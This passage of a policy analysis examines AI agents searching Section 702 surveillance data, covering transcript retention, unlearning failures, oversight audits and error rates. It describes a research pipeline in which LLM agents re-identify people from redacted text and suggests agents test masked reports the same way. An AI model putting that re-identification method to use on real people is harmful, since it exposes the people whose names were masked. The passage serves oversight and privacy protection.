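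That reasoning would not hold for an AI agent's transcript. An agent receives the results of each search as text, so a full record of its work contains every email it read. Auditors need that record to detect searches that the agent runs with its own code. But if the agency keeps complete transcripts indefinitely, they become a second store of raw data, organized by investigation and not subject to the usual deletion deadlines.

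One solution is for an agency to keep two records. The permanent one would hold the search terms, the time, the responsible person and reference numbers for the messages returned, so once a message was deleted, its number would no longer lead to its contents. The agency would keep the full transcript for one year, following the FBI's rule for audit systems. An inspector in the third year could then see that the agent had retrieved a message, but not whether the message supported the reason the analyst gave. The agency could reduce this problem by auditing most transcripts within the first year.

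An AI agent's working files and memory raise a separate problem. The FBI allows staff to copy raw data into a temporary working system when its main systems cannot do the job. Only technical staff and people working on the investigation may use it, and the FBI must document what it removes. A folder where an agent stores 500 emails fits this rule, but a memory that carries facts between investigations does not, because an analyst on an unrelated case could receive the Houston supplier's information without searching for it. The agent's memory therefore has to be separate for each investigation and subject to the same five-year limit.

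### Recalling reports

Deleting a message does not remove it from reports that have already quoted it. When an agency finds that a report relied on data it should have purged, it must send the recipients a recall notice. An intelligence community policy memorandum sets out the steps, and ODNI told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in February 2025 that the agencies knew what to do.

The agencies were still planning how to reach recipients outside the FBI, NSA, CIA and NCTC. ODNI was also investigating systems that may contain information from recalled reports even though storing reports is not their main purpose. It had not yet established whether there was a reasonable way to find and remove that information. The court asked for an update by January 30, 2026.

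An AI assistant that answers questions from an agency's files can keep information from a report after the agency deletes it. Suppose the FBI recalls a report that names the Houston supplier. A department that received the report deletes it, but the department's assistant has already used it to draft three briefings and has stored passages in its index. Someone who later asks the assistant about the Karachi network may still get the supplier's name, and the answer may not cite the recalled report. For the recall to work, the assistant has to record which reports it used for each answer, and the recall has to cover the index and the drafts as well as the recipient's copy.

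### Models trained on the data

Training a model on raw data creates a copy that is much harder to delete. The model stores what it learns in its weights, often billions of numbers, and no single number holds the supplier's email. Models can still reproduce some of their training text word for word, especially passages that appeared many times in the training data.

The FBI's procedures do not mention model weights, but their definition of a storage system is broad enough to include a model in some cases. It covers any program or process that "retains or provides access to" raw data in electronic form, and a model that can reproduce an intercepted email arguably does both. As at the NSA, engineers may work on raw data when this is necessary to create or test systems. But the FBI's exception lifts only the limits on who may review the data and why, so the deletion deadlines would still apply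 to an engineer who trains a model under it.

The most reliable way to remove data from a model is to retrain it without that data. Researchers have tried to avoid the expense of retraining with "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it no longer reveals particular information. The main question in testing these methods is whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

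Asking a model about deleted information is a weak test of whether the information is gone. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave a simulated attacker some of the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The attacker briefly trained the model on those facts, then asked it about other supposedly forgotten facts that could not be guessed from them. The model regained 88 percent of its original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been there. The unlearning methods looked better on facts that a model had learned in a late, separate round of training, which is probably how an agency would add its own data to a commercial model. But Deeb and Roger warned that tests on such facts may overstate how well unlearning works.

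Compression, a routine step that stores each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, can bring the information back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested this on models that had gone through unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the models on average retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After strong compression, they retained 83 percent. An agency could therefore test a model, find that unlearning had worked, and then unknowingly undo the deletion by compressing the model for deployment.

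Leaving data out of training works better than removing it afterward. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the data before training. The resulting models resisted relearning the missing material for as many as 10,000 further training steps, more than ten times as well as models treated after training. The same lesson applies to an agency deciding when to delete personal data, although the study filtered technical knowledge rather than one person's emails.

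An inspector would also struggle to prove that a message had been removed from a model. One common test, membership inference, uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that even strong versions of this test had limited success in realistic conditions. A negative result would therefore be poor evidence that an agency had complied.

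The safest rule is not to train on raw data, and to let a model read messages only when a lawful search returns them. The messages then stay in a database, where the agency can delete them. If an agency has a strong reason to train, it could leave the main model unchanged and train a separate, small add-on file of weights on the data from each yearly certification. All unreviewed data from one certification has the same five-year deadline, so the agency could delete the file at that deadline.

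That would not handle purges, which may be required at any time. If the FBI discovered in the second year that one target was an American, it would have to rebuild the file without that person's messages. This should be practical for a small file, and regulators have demanded more drastic steps from companies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures, along with the pictures it had wrongly kept.

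## Masking names and reviewing reports before they are shared

Most officials who use Section 702 intelligence never see the raw data, only reports in which an analyst has picked out a few facts. Deleting the Houston supplier's emails on time does little to protect him if a report with his name in it has already reached the agencies that license exports or prosecute smugglers. The minimization procedures therefore limit what may go into a report and when it may name an American. At the NSA, an analyst must also check the information before it is shared.

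### What may leave the raw data

An agency may share what an American wrote if it is foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. This table shows how the rules apply to the supplier's emails.

| What the email contains | May the agency share it? | May it name the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| An offer to ship controlled sensors through Dubai without a license | Yes, if the information is necessary to counter the weapons threat | Usually only if readers need the name to understand the report |
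| Details of his divorce | No | No |
| An admission of tax fraud | Yes, for law enforcement purposes | Yes |

The statute's ban on naming Americans exempts intelligence about weapons proliferation. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, all of the agencies generally mask the names in that intelligence anyway.

The FBI's minimization procedures have separate provisions for sharing information with federal, state, local and tribal officials, foreign governments, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court tracks some of this information after the first recipient gets it. Every year the government must report how many Section 702 items it gave the center and how many times the center passed such information to other law enforcement bodies.

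Strict sharing rules can also make up for a loose search rule. One example is the exception for NSA searches about foreigners who want to enter the United States. Before the agency shares information about an American found in such a search, a senior NSA official must determine in writing that it fits one of a few categories, such as evidence of a crime or an imminent threat to life or property. In 2025 the government narrowed another category, significant foreign intelligence, to information necessary to protect against terrorism or the drug trade. The NSA told the court that it had never shared information about an American under this provision. An agency that let software search broadly could likewise require approval from a more senior official for anything the software's searches contributed to a report.

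### Why the court refused the drug-trade procedures

The court's February 2025 refusal of the drug-trade certification shows why the sharing rules need to be explicit. Under the older certifications, targets must have information about a particular foreign government, terrorist group or similar subject. The new one let the NSA target any foreigner abroad who was likely to have information about the international trade in drugs such as illicit opioids and cocaine. Targets did not need a link to a foreign power, and the court expected some of them to be minor figures.

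A hypothetical shipping clerk in Rotterdam who handles chemical cargoes might send a few messages about the drug trade, but most would be about other work, friends and family. The court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many messages collected under the certification would not be foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans.

The clerk's cousin in New Jersey might write that a container of chemicals arrived late. This could *relate to* the drug trade, but information about an American must be *necessary* to countering it, and this probably isn't. The procedures included this stricter test only by referring to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence. The government argued that the reference was enough and that its staff knew the standard well. The judge wanted the procedures to state the test and explain how to apply it when searching, keeping and sharing information.

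He also objected to the rules on evidence of crime. The FBI may not use raw data from this certification in its investigations, but the NSA and CIA may send it evidence of drug offenses by Americans, so sharing could turn a foreign intelligence program into a source of ordinary drug cases. For some drug offenses, the NSA had proposed that a high-level official must first find in writing that the offense involved significant quantities or made the drugs more lethal, and that sharing the evidence was necessary to protect against serious crime. But the NSA had not extended this safeguard to offenses involving the drugs the certification covered, and the judge said it should.

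According to ODNI (2025), the government amended the NSA's and CIA's procedures to address the court's comments and won approval that April. On March 18, between the comments and the approval, the same judge renewed the three older certifications, although their procedures also leave the "necessary" test implicit. He reasoned that their targets were much less likely to produce information about Americans that failed the test. He added that the government could adopt the clearer wording in those procedures too.

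The missing wording matters more if software drafts the reports. An experienced analyst may know the "necessary" test from training, as the government argued. A language model depends much more on the text that engineers give it, and the older procedures define the test only by a cross-reference to the statute. The practical guidance that the judge wanted for analysts, with examples of information that passes and fails the test, would also be the most useful thing to put in a model's instructions.

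### Masking and unmasking

Suppose the supplier is called Tobias Wrenfield, an invented name. An analyst's notes might read: "On March 5, Tobias Wrenfield, owner of Wrenfield Controls in Houston, offered to ship the pressure sensors through Dubai without an export license." After masking, the report reads: "On March 5, a U.S. person offered to ship the pressure sensors through Dubai without an export license." Masking also removes the company's name, because the company is a U.S. person too.

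*Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* defines what counts as identifying someone. A name, an address or a "unique title", such as mayor of Houston, always counts. Other personal identifiers count when they appear in connection with the person's activities or with related activities of others.

The definition is less helpful for descriptions. An analyst might replace Wrenfield's name with "the owner of a Houston sensor company that exhibited at the spring trade fair". The description contains no name, address or title, but anyone with the exhibitor list could probably work out who he is. FISA forbids sharing protected information "in a manner that identifies" an American, and whether a description does so depends on what the reader can learn from the whole sentence. The FBI's search rules already account for such combinations of details, and a masking rule should too.

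A reader who needs the name can ask for it. In the Wrenfield case, the process would work like this:

1. An export-control officer reads the masked report and sees that the shipment may be illegal.
2. The officer asks the NSA for the name and explains why the job requires it.
3. The NSA decides whether the officer needs the identity to understand the intelligence or judge its importance, or whether the information is evidence of a crime to be shared for law enforcement.
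4. If so, the NSA gives the officer the name. Other readers still see "a U.S. person".

This request should be granted, since nobody can stop a shipment from an unknown company, but a request made out of curiosity should be denied. Like the requirement to give a written reason for a search, the process makes officials explain why they want to know about a particular American, and it leaves a record. But it works only if readers cannot find the name themselves.

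### Identifying people from text without names

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often language models can identify the author of a text after the name is removed. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing names, account handles and personal web addresses but keeping employers, interests and demographic details. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

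The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some details removed to protect the scientists. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had described their past research. It named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could judge, and two wrongly. In the other 22 cases it refused or gave no answer.

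Another experiment matched two large collections of records, which is closer to what a government department could do. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts with the identifying details removed. The method had four steps:

1. A language model wrote a short profile of each person from the raw text.
2. The system turned each profile into an embedding and picked the 100 accounts closest in meaning to each LinkedIn profile.
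3. One model chose the most likely match from the 100, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the system discarded matches below a chosen level.

The table gives the share of people each method found when at most 10 percent, or at most 1 percent, of its proposed matches could be wrong.

| Method | 10 percent wrong | 1 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|
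| Older technique that compares listed attributes, such as city and employer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Closest embedding only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then models that choose and check | 54.2% | 45.1% |

A department with its own records could do the same to a masked report. The Commerce Department holds export-license applications that describe companies, products and routes. An official could ask an AI assistant which applicant best fits the description in the report. The official could then learn Wrenfield's name without making an unmasking request, so the NSA would have no record of it. Foreign governments that receive reports could compare them with their own customs data.

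The results depend heavily on how much the text reveals. Lermen and colleagues also took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, separated their posts in the site's main film forum from those in smaller forums, and tried to match the two sets using only opinions about films. With one film in common, the system matched 3 percent of users at the 10 percent error level. With ten or more, it matched 48 percent. One masked sentence about a shipment through Dubai reveals little about who the supplier is. But if ten reports over two years mention the same unnamed supplier, an assistant that can search all of them can combine the city from one, the product from another and the trade fair from a third. An analyst who masks each report separately would not see that risk.

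These experiments may overstate the danger in some respects. Their subjects had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were not hiding, and they had written far more about themselves than an intelligence report would contain. In the matching tests, the right answer was always in the collection. By contrast, if the supplier is not in the official's records, any name the assistant produces will be wrong.

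A wrong guess at a masked name can do as much harm as a correct one. In the first experiment, one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong. An official who trusted such an answer might start looking into another Houston exporter whom the intelligence never mentioned. The unmasking process avoids this because the NSA knows whom the analyst was writing about. Because of this risk alone, agencies should forbid readers to use AI tools to guess masked identities and should log what readers ask their AI assistants about reports.

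### Whether software would mask more reliably

The first argument for automatic masking is that people make mistakes. A tired analyst may mask a name in the first paragraph but miss it in a footnote, or mask a supplier's name but not his company's. Software can check every line of every report, including attachments and file names, against the same list. People are also poor at recognizing Americans consistently, as the FBI's tens of thousands of mislabeled searches in 2021 showed.

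A language model may be better than either an analyst or a list at noticing who is American. Like the FBI, the NSA presumes that people whose location is unknown are not American unless the circumstances suggest otherwise. An American in Lisbon who writes from a free email account could therefore appear in a report by name. If one of her messages mentions voting by mail in Ohio, an analyst who has read only the others will miss the clue. A model that has read them all could flag it before the report goes out, protecting her with the same skill that makes masked text easier to decode.

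Consistent masking is still not enough if the rule covers too little. In the Hacker News experiment, the researchers told the language model doing the redaction to leave in employers, interests and similar details, which they considered too broad to identify anyone alone. The agent identified two-thirds of the people from what was left, and there is no sign that careless redaction explains the results. Software that perfectly removed every name, address and title from the NSA's reports would likewise leave in other details that could identify people.

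The technology would be better used to test each masked draft before release. An agent could try to identify "a U.S. person", and the analyst could then cut or generalize the details that identified the supplier. "Exhibited at the spring trade fair" might become "attended an industry event". The agent would have to use copies of public records on the agency's own network, because typing the details of an intercepted message into a web search engine would reveal them to the company that runs it. The agency should also delete the agent's guesses once the analyst has revised the draft, or it would accumulate a list of masked Americans and their likely names.

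This test would not catch everything. Even if one agent can't identify a masked name from public records, a newer model or a reader with license files might. The test would also force analysts to make hard choices. The sensors and the Dubai route may identify the supplier to a customs officer, but they are also the reason for sending the report. In such cases an agency can do more by limiting who receives the report than by removing further details.

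### The analyst's review

The NSA must have a human analyst review Section 702 information before sharing it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted this requirement in footnote 31 of its April 2024 opinion, which also approved the CIA's data-mining tool. In March 2025 the court ordered the government to promptly report any change to the requirement and any case in which the NSA discovered that it had shared such information without that review. The order applies only to the NSA, although the FBI and CIA also share information from the program.

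Under the order, the court would therefore learn if the NSA decided to let software send reports by itself. Sending a report also goes beyond "processing" under the NSA's definition, because it presents information to people. A gradual change in what analysts do would be harder to notice. The order does not specify what counts as a review, so the NSA could keep an analyst at the end of the process while software did more and more of the earlier work.

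The NSA's procedures suggest that an analyst needs to see the message itself, or at least who sent it, who received it and where they were. The analyst must determine whether the message is foreign or domestic, which depends on whether at least one participant was outside the United States. The analyst must also check that the message is to or from a target and does not merely mention one, and decide whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A summary that reads "the supplier agreed to the Dubai route" doesn't show who the participants were or where they were.

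Each agency also has special rules for communications between lawyers and clients. Since the 2025 revisions, all four agencies' rules recognize that an expert witness hired by the defense may take part in them. A model could easily summarize an email from a defense expert as technical advice about sensors. An analyst who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that the privilege rules applied.

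Volume is likely to be the larger problem. Suppose an analyst now writes and checks eight reports in an eight-hour day. If a model drafts 200 and the analyst only approves them, each one gets less than two and a half minutes. That is enough time to judge whether a paragraph sounds right, but not to check it against the original messages. Plausible errors would get through, such as a claim that the supplier "agreed" to ship the sensors when he had only asked about the price. A reader at the Commerce Department could not detect the mistake, because the NSA would have removed the supplier's own words along with his name.

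In the study by Lermen and colleagues, the agent matched 11 of the interviewed scientists to academic profiles. The researchers checked each match against the interview transcripts and found that two transcripts contradicted the profiles. Even with only 11 matches to check, they could not be certain about the other nine. An analyst with hundreds of drafts to review and no easy way to check them against the original messages would probably catch fewer of the errors.

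Software could also improve the review. A drafting tool could link each sentence to the message that supports it and show the supplier's original words beside the summary. A second model could check the draft against the messages and mark doubtful claims, much as the matching experiment used a stronger model to check the first one's choice. The analyst could then focus on the claims that matter most to the person in the report: whether he is American, whether the information is necessary, and whether the allegations about him are true. But analysts might come to trust too readily whatever the second model leaves unmarked.

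The NSA could test how well its analysts review drafts by planting errors. It could change "asked" to "agreed" in a small share of drafts, or leave a name unmasked, and count how many of these errors the analysts catch before the drafts go out. The results would help it decide how many drafts one person may approve in a day. The NSA should also record which source messages the analyst opened before approving each report. The court's order requires it to report information that went out without an analyst's review, and it cannot tell from a record of the approval alone whether the analyst read anything beyond the draft.

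## Auditing searches and measuring error rates

The NSA would have to plant errors in draft reports to learn how often its analysts miss them. The government already has error rates for searches, because Justice Department lawyers check what FBI staff looked for and report violations to the FISC. In 2025, about 1% of FBI searches for information about Americans broke a rule, a far lower rate than in 2021. But the lawyers can check only what the FBI records, and they usually see the stated reason for a search, not the evidence behind it.

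### How the checks work

RISAA requires the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that FBI staff label as a U.S.-person query. The department's lawyers start on each week's searches the following week, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. They cannot open the FBI's search systems, so the FBI sends them logs. If a log leaves a question open, they ask the FBI's internal auditors for the approval form or case records, or they email the person who ran the search. Every quarter they also review all batch jobs, searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians and journalists, and searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

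Searches that staff label as foreign get much less attention. The lawyers sample them during reviews of individual field offices, where they also interview staff and give training. They planned to review the offices in Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles every other year and the rest every three or four years, but have since said that staffing may change this schedule. They also occasionally sample searches from across the FBI.

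The department notifies the court of each violation and files a quarterly report that lists the number of searches for Americans, the number that staff labeled wrongly, the batch jobs run with and without a lawyer's approval, and every search made only for evidence of a crime. The report for the fall of 2024 listed 348 of these crime-only searches, almost all of which would have been illegal without RISAA's exception for evidence owed to defendants. FBI staff opened message contents after 62 of the 348 searches.

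### The measured error rates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported five error rates in its March 2025 opinion, and the inspector general later gave figures for a full year of searches for information about Americans. All the rates in this table measure how often searches failed the query standard, which covers a search's purpose, factual basis and tailoring.

| Reported | Searches the lawyers checked | Failures |
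|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Reviews summarized in that month's court opinion | 1.8% |
| April 2024 | Reviews summarized in that month's court opinion | 4.2% |
| September 2024 | Reviews summarized in that month's court opinion | 1.1% |
| March 2025 | 19,364 searches in 17 field divisions, August 2023 to October 2024 | 171 (0.9%) |
| March 2025 | 4,732 searches for Americans since RISAA | 31 (0.66%) |
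| October 2025 | 9,089 searches for Americans, April 2024 to April 2025 | 68 (0.75%) |

The first four rates do not form a clear trend, because each depends on which offices the lawyers had visited. In the March 2025 figures, one division failed on 46 of 396 searches, or 11.6 percent. It ran 2 percent of the searches in the table but accounted for more than a quarter of the failures. The combined rate for the other 16 divisions was 0.66 percent.

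The inspector general's yearly figures, which are easier to compare, show that the share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022 and to less than 1 percent in the year after RISAA. The FBI's internal auditors found a similar improvement in their own samples, which also included searches of data collected under individual court orders. In those samples, 82 percent of searches met the standard in the year to March 2021, and 96 percent did in a smaller sample from July 2021 to March 2022.

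The reasons for the 68 failures are also reassuring:

- In 37 cases, the user mistyped the search term.
- In 13 cases, the search was too broad, almost always because the user left out a limit that a lawyer had approved, such as a type of case.
- In 18 cases, the user did not have enough facts to expect foreign intelligence.

A typing error breaks the standard because the FBI has no facts about whoever owns the mistyped address. If an agent gets one letter of the Houston supplier's email address wrong, the search may bring up a stranger's messages. That is an intrusion, but a less serious one than deliberately searching for thousands of campaign donors. Only about one search in 500 had the more serious fault of being based on too few facts.

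Another 59 searches broke a different rule, usually because the user had not gotten a lawyer's approval first. If those count as violations too, 98.6 percent of the searches complied. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet on the intelligence agencies' public website, gives a figure of 98.9 percent for 2025.

These rates measure compliance with the rules in force at the time, so a change in the rules can change the rate even if staff behave the same way. When the lawyers checked 10,667 searches that staff had labeled as foreign, they found 149 violations. One user committed 43 of them by searching for spam in order to mark it as irrelevant. Those spam searches would have been legal under the procedures the court approved in September 2024. The court's March 2026 ruling on filtering tools may have the opposite effect by turning actions that nobody counted as searches into violations.

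### Recording who is American

The person running a search labels the identifier as American or foreign, and that label determines whether the search gets a full audit. The FBI calls it an "undermark" when someone labels an American's identifier as foreign, and an "overmark" when someone does the reverse. An overmark creates some paperwork for the user, but the lawyers won't see an undermarked search unless it turns up in a sample.

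In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 U.S.-person queries to the court. It also reported 56 undermarks, which are not part of that count because staff had recorded them as searches for foreigners. Of these, 32 came from searches for evidence owed to defendants. The government reported 261 overmarks as well, 113 of which staff had made deliberately while testing and updating systems. The court still concluded that the FBI needed to keep better records.

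Successive court opinions reported that 5.7 percent, then 2.3 percent, then 7.5 percent of labels were wrong, the last in a small sample where one office made most of the errors. In the year after RISAA, the lawyers found 66 undermarks, about 0.6 percent of the foreign-labeled searches they checked. One user who followed outdated guidance made 37 of them.

Even a rate of 0.6 percent matters, because the FBI searches for foreigners much more often than for Americans. The lawyers found 64 of those undermarks in samples from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, each covering two or three months. If these offices are typical of the fifty or so field offices, the FBI probably runs several hundred unrecorded searches for Americans a year, perhaps one for every ten or twenty it records. This rough estimate suggests that the yearly totals are somewhat too low even without the participants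 filter.

Software could do better on the easy cases. The FBI's internal auditors have developed a tool called Query Assistant, due for launch in August 2025, that recognizes American phone numbers, street and internet addresses, passport numbers and Social Security numbers. If the user has labeled one of these as foreign, the tool asks for confirmation. It would probably catch many careless mistakes, but a user could still confirm the wrong label. One FBI employee labeled an American as foreign on purpose to read the results without writing a reason. To stop that, the software would have to send the mismatch to someone else.

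Names and free email addresses are harder, because the answer depends on what the FBI already knows, such as the Houston street address in the supplier's signature. A language model could search the case file for such clues faster than a person. It should not search the whole store of raw data for them, because looking up the supplier there is the search that the label is supposed to regulate. It also should not guess from the name alone. It might treat an American called Mohammed Khan as foreign and a Canadian called John Smith as American, so some Americans would lose protection because of their family's origins.

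Such software should lean toward labeling people as American, because mistaking an American for a foreigner is much worse than the reverse. Suppose it rechecked 10,000 searches labeled as foreign, of which 60 were really for Americans. If it caught 90 percent of those 60 and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest, a lawyer would have 253 searches to review, and 54 of them would be real mistakes. One person could reasonably review that many, whereas nobody now rereads all 10,000.

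### What the error rates miss

The lawyers can audit only logged searches, so the rate of violations for the participants filter remains unknown, as Goitein (2026) told senators. That rate may have been higher than the rate for logged searches, because the filter skipped steps that may have made staff more careful, such as giving a written reason.

The logged reason for a search can also make the search look better justified than it was. For example, an FBI agent might write that the supplier offered on March 5 to ship sensors through Dubai, when the message came from another exporter with the same surname. The reason is specific and refers to a foreign threat, so a reviewing lawyer has little cause to question it. To find the mistake, the lawyer would have to ask the FBI for the message and compare it with the reason. Reviewers do request more information, but they are most likely to do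 so when the written reason seems weak.

Staff do not have to write down a reason for searches about foreigners, so when auditors ask about one weeks or months later, the user may no longer remember why they ran it. At least one medium-sized FBI field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every search since June 2023. Its staff told the inspector general that the extra work was not unreasonable and that they liked having a record to protect them. Some witnesses elsewhere in the FBI thought the same rule would be a heavy burden for users who run hundreds of searches. AI agents would weaken that objection because they can record a reason for each search as they work.

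The figures from different bodies are also less independent than they look. The inspector general did not re-examine individual searches and relied on the legal judgments of the Justice Department's lawyers, its experts in the subject. The court relies mostly on the same lawyers' notices. If those lawyers misread the standard or never saw a kind of search, the inspector general and the court would probably repeat the error or omission.

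### Late notices from the NSA

Violations can also reach reviewers late. If the NSA learns that a target is in the United States or is an American, it must stop collecting from that person without delay and tell the Justice Department and ODNI within five business days. On August 27, 2024, it began moving this reporting to a new computer system. In the three months to August, it had sent 63 notices late, covering about 22 targets. In the following three months, it sent 889 notices late, covering about 231 targets, with an average delay of about 11 business days.

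In 828 of the 889 cases, someone had used a targeted account or phone in the United States, or the NSA could not resolve conflicting evidence about where the target was. In the other 61, the target turned out to be an American. The government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the new system had delayed only the notices, not the end of collection, and had not caused more targeting mistakes. That may well be true, but the outside reviewers who could have confirmed it got their information late. The court ordered an explanation by June 2025 and an update every 90 days until the NSA fixed the problem.

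These notices concern targets, not searches, so they do not affect the FBI's error rates. But they show how easily a software change can disrupt oversight while the underlying work continues. An agency that lets AI agents search raw data would depend on logs, alerts and reports that engineers update constantly. It should test those after each change, just as it tests the search function. For example, it could simulate a violation and check that the notice arrives on time.

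### The inspector general's findings

Congress ordered the inspector general's review in RISAA. The report, published in October 2025, concluded that the FBI had carried out all of the law's search reforms and no longer appeared to run improper searches for Americans on a wide scale. It credited changes including lawyers' approval, written reasons and the opt-in default, but did not try to measure the effect of each one. Because the review covered only one year, the inspector general declined to conclude that the problem was over.

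The review also examined how the FBI disciplines staff. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the bureau considered more than 800 cases under its accountability rules and found negligence in six. It referred another employee's searches for journalists to its internal investigators as possible misconduct. The inspector general found that suspensions of access to raw FISA data were not automatic and that officials sometimes waived them, for instance after a typing error, although *Section 702 By the Numbers* gives the impression that anyone involved in a violation loses access immediately. Even so, some staff called the penalties "FISA jail", and witnesses thought fear of them was one reason the FBI was running fewer searches.

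The FBI's deputy director must personally approve the most sensitive searches, but the bureau records only the requests that are approved. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, recalled refusing several, and another witness remembered two or three refusals. The inspector general could not examine them because the FBI had kept no records. Without records of refusals, an auditor cannot tell a careful approver, whether human or software, from one who agrees to everything. The inspector general recommended keeping a record of every request. The FBI replied that this would take additional resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough.

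The inspector general also recommended that the Justice Department keep reviewing every search for an American even after RISAA's requirement ended, and that the FBI's auditors stop repeating that work and look at other areas. It asked the FBI to study the risks before letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve searches.

### The state of the oversight bodies

RISAA's requirement to audit every search for an American was due to end on April 20, 2026. Unless Congress moved that date when it extended Section 702 that spring, the Justice Department can now choose whether to continue the full review. In its response to the inspector general, the FBI promised to keep working with the department's lawyers to review all such searches.

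The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing is weaker than Attorney General William Barr intended when he authorized it in 2020 with an assistant director as its leader. In March 2025 its staff learned that the FBI would move it into the Inspection Division and abolish that post. The assistant director resigned the next month, and an acting section chief took over. The office's national security audit unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen jobs vacant. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped the office from filling them, and the contractors' agreement ends in 2026. Justice Department lawyers told the inspector general that the office did not yet have the expertise to decide alone which violations to report to the court.

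The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published full studies of Section 702 in 2014 and 2023, and Congress wrote several of the board's 2023 recommendations into RISAA. In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Its staff can still describe a program accurately, as they did with the participants filter, but they cannot adopt recommendations in the board's name.

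Outsiders have to rely on lawsuits to get records of violations. *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) describes an attempt by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, to get FBI letters to Congress about violations. A federal judge gave the FBI until April 10, 2026, to process 28 pages. The FBI missed the deadline by three days, although the records indicate that it had finished its review on March 23. It then released 14 heavily redacted pages and withheld the other 14. In June the Cato Institute (2026) reported that the FBI planned to start releasing a larger set in August, with 128 pages in the first month. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the delay left lawmakers and the public with little to read before Congress voted on the Section 702 program.

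### What happens if agents do the searching

The Justice Department can check every search for an American because FBI staff run so few of them. AI agents could quickly increase the number. An analyst who asks about a procurement network may make one search and read the results, while an agent may search for every name it finds. If each of the 7,413 searches in 2025 had become 50 agent searches, the department's lawyers would have had 370,650 to audit. At the 0.66 percent error rate, about 2,400 would have failed the query standard, compared with about 49 at the actual volume.

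If a lawyer needed ten minutes to audit each search, the present total would take about 1,200 hours a year, less than one person's full-time work. The larger total would take almost 62,000 hours, the full-time work of about 34 lawyers. Requiring approval before each search would put a similar burden on the FBI's own attorneys.

Auditing a random sample would take much less work than reviewing every search. A sample of about 24,000 searches could estimate an error rate of 0.66 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point. But it would find only about 160 of the 2,400 failures, so the department could tell the court how often agents broke the rules without knowing about most of the Americans affected.

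The error rate would probably change. An AI agent that copies an address from a message should rarely mistype it, and software can enforce limits on dates or cases. If those mistakes disappeared and the only improper searches left were those made without enough supporting facts, 370,650 searches would still include about 730 improper ones at the rate in the inspector general's review. FBI staff have made 18 such searches in a year.

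An AI agent's error rate could also be much worse. People make mistakes in different ways, so most of their errors stay small, but every copy of an agent follows the same instructions. The one user with outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 undermarks. If engineers gave outdated guidance to an agent that all FBI staff used, the error could affect thousands of searches before a reviewer noticed. The 0.66 percent rate comes from people working separately, so it cannot predict how a single widely used system would fail. An agency would have to measure that system from the beginning and again after each update.

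### What automated auditing could add

Simple software could do much of the checking without AI. Of the 68 searches that failed the standard, about 50 did so because the user mistyped a term or ran a broader search than the facts supported. Most of these searches did not match what a lawyer had approved. A program could confirm that an approval exists and block the search until it matches the approval. The FBI's main system asks users to type in the approver's name and the date. Some witnesses wanted the approval form built into the system, which they described as "antiquated", but it cannot support that change. The FBI plans to replace the system but had not set a date.

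Language models would be more useful for the 18 searches that lacked facts. An auditing model could read the messages cited in the written reason for a search, check whether they support each claim, and flag unsupported claims for a lawyer. It could do this for searches about foreigners too, if staff or agents recorded their reasons. The oversight board recommended in 2023 that the FBI explore machine learning for its audits. RISAA then required a study of technology for monitoring searches in near real time, which ODNI sent to Congress in July 2025.

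People would still have to check an auditing model's work. If a model examined the 370,650 searches, caught 80 percent of the 2,400 failures and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the proper searches, lawyers would have about 5,600 flagged searches to check, fewer than they review now. But the model would also have passed about 480 improper searches among the roughly 365,000 it cleared. To find even ten of them, the lawyers would have to check about 7,600 randomly chosen cleared searches. More than half of their work would go into checking these, and a department under pressure to save money would be tempted to cut that part first.

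The auditing model would also need good examples of what counts as a violation. If engineers trained it on the FBI's approved searches from 2017 to 2021, it would learn the lenient reading of the standard that the court criticized. Notices of past violations are a better source, and Query Assistant already compares proposed searches with them. But the notices cover only the kinds of violation that reviewers have recognized, so a model trained on notices from before 2024 would not have learned to flag the participants filter.

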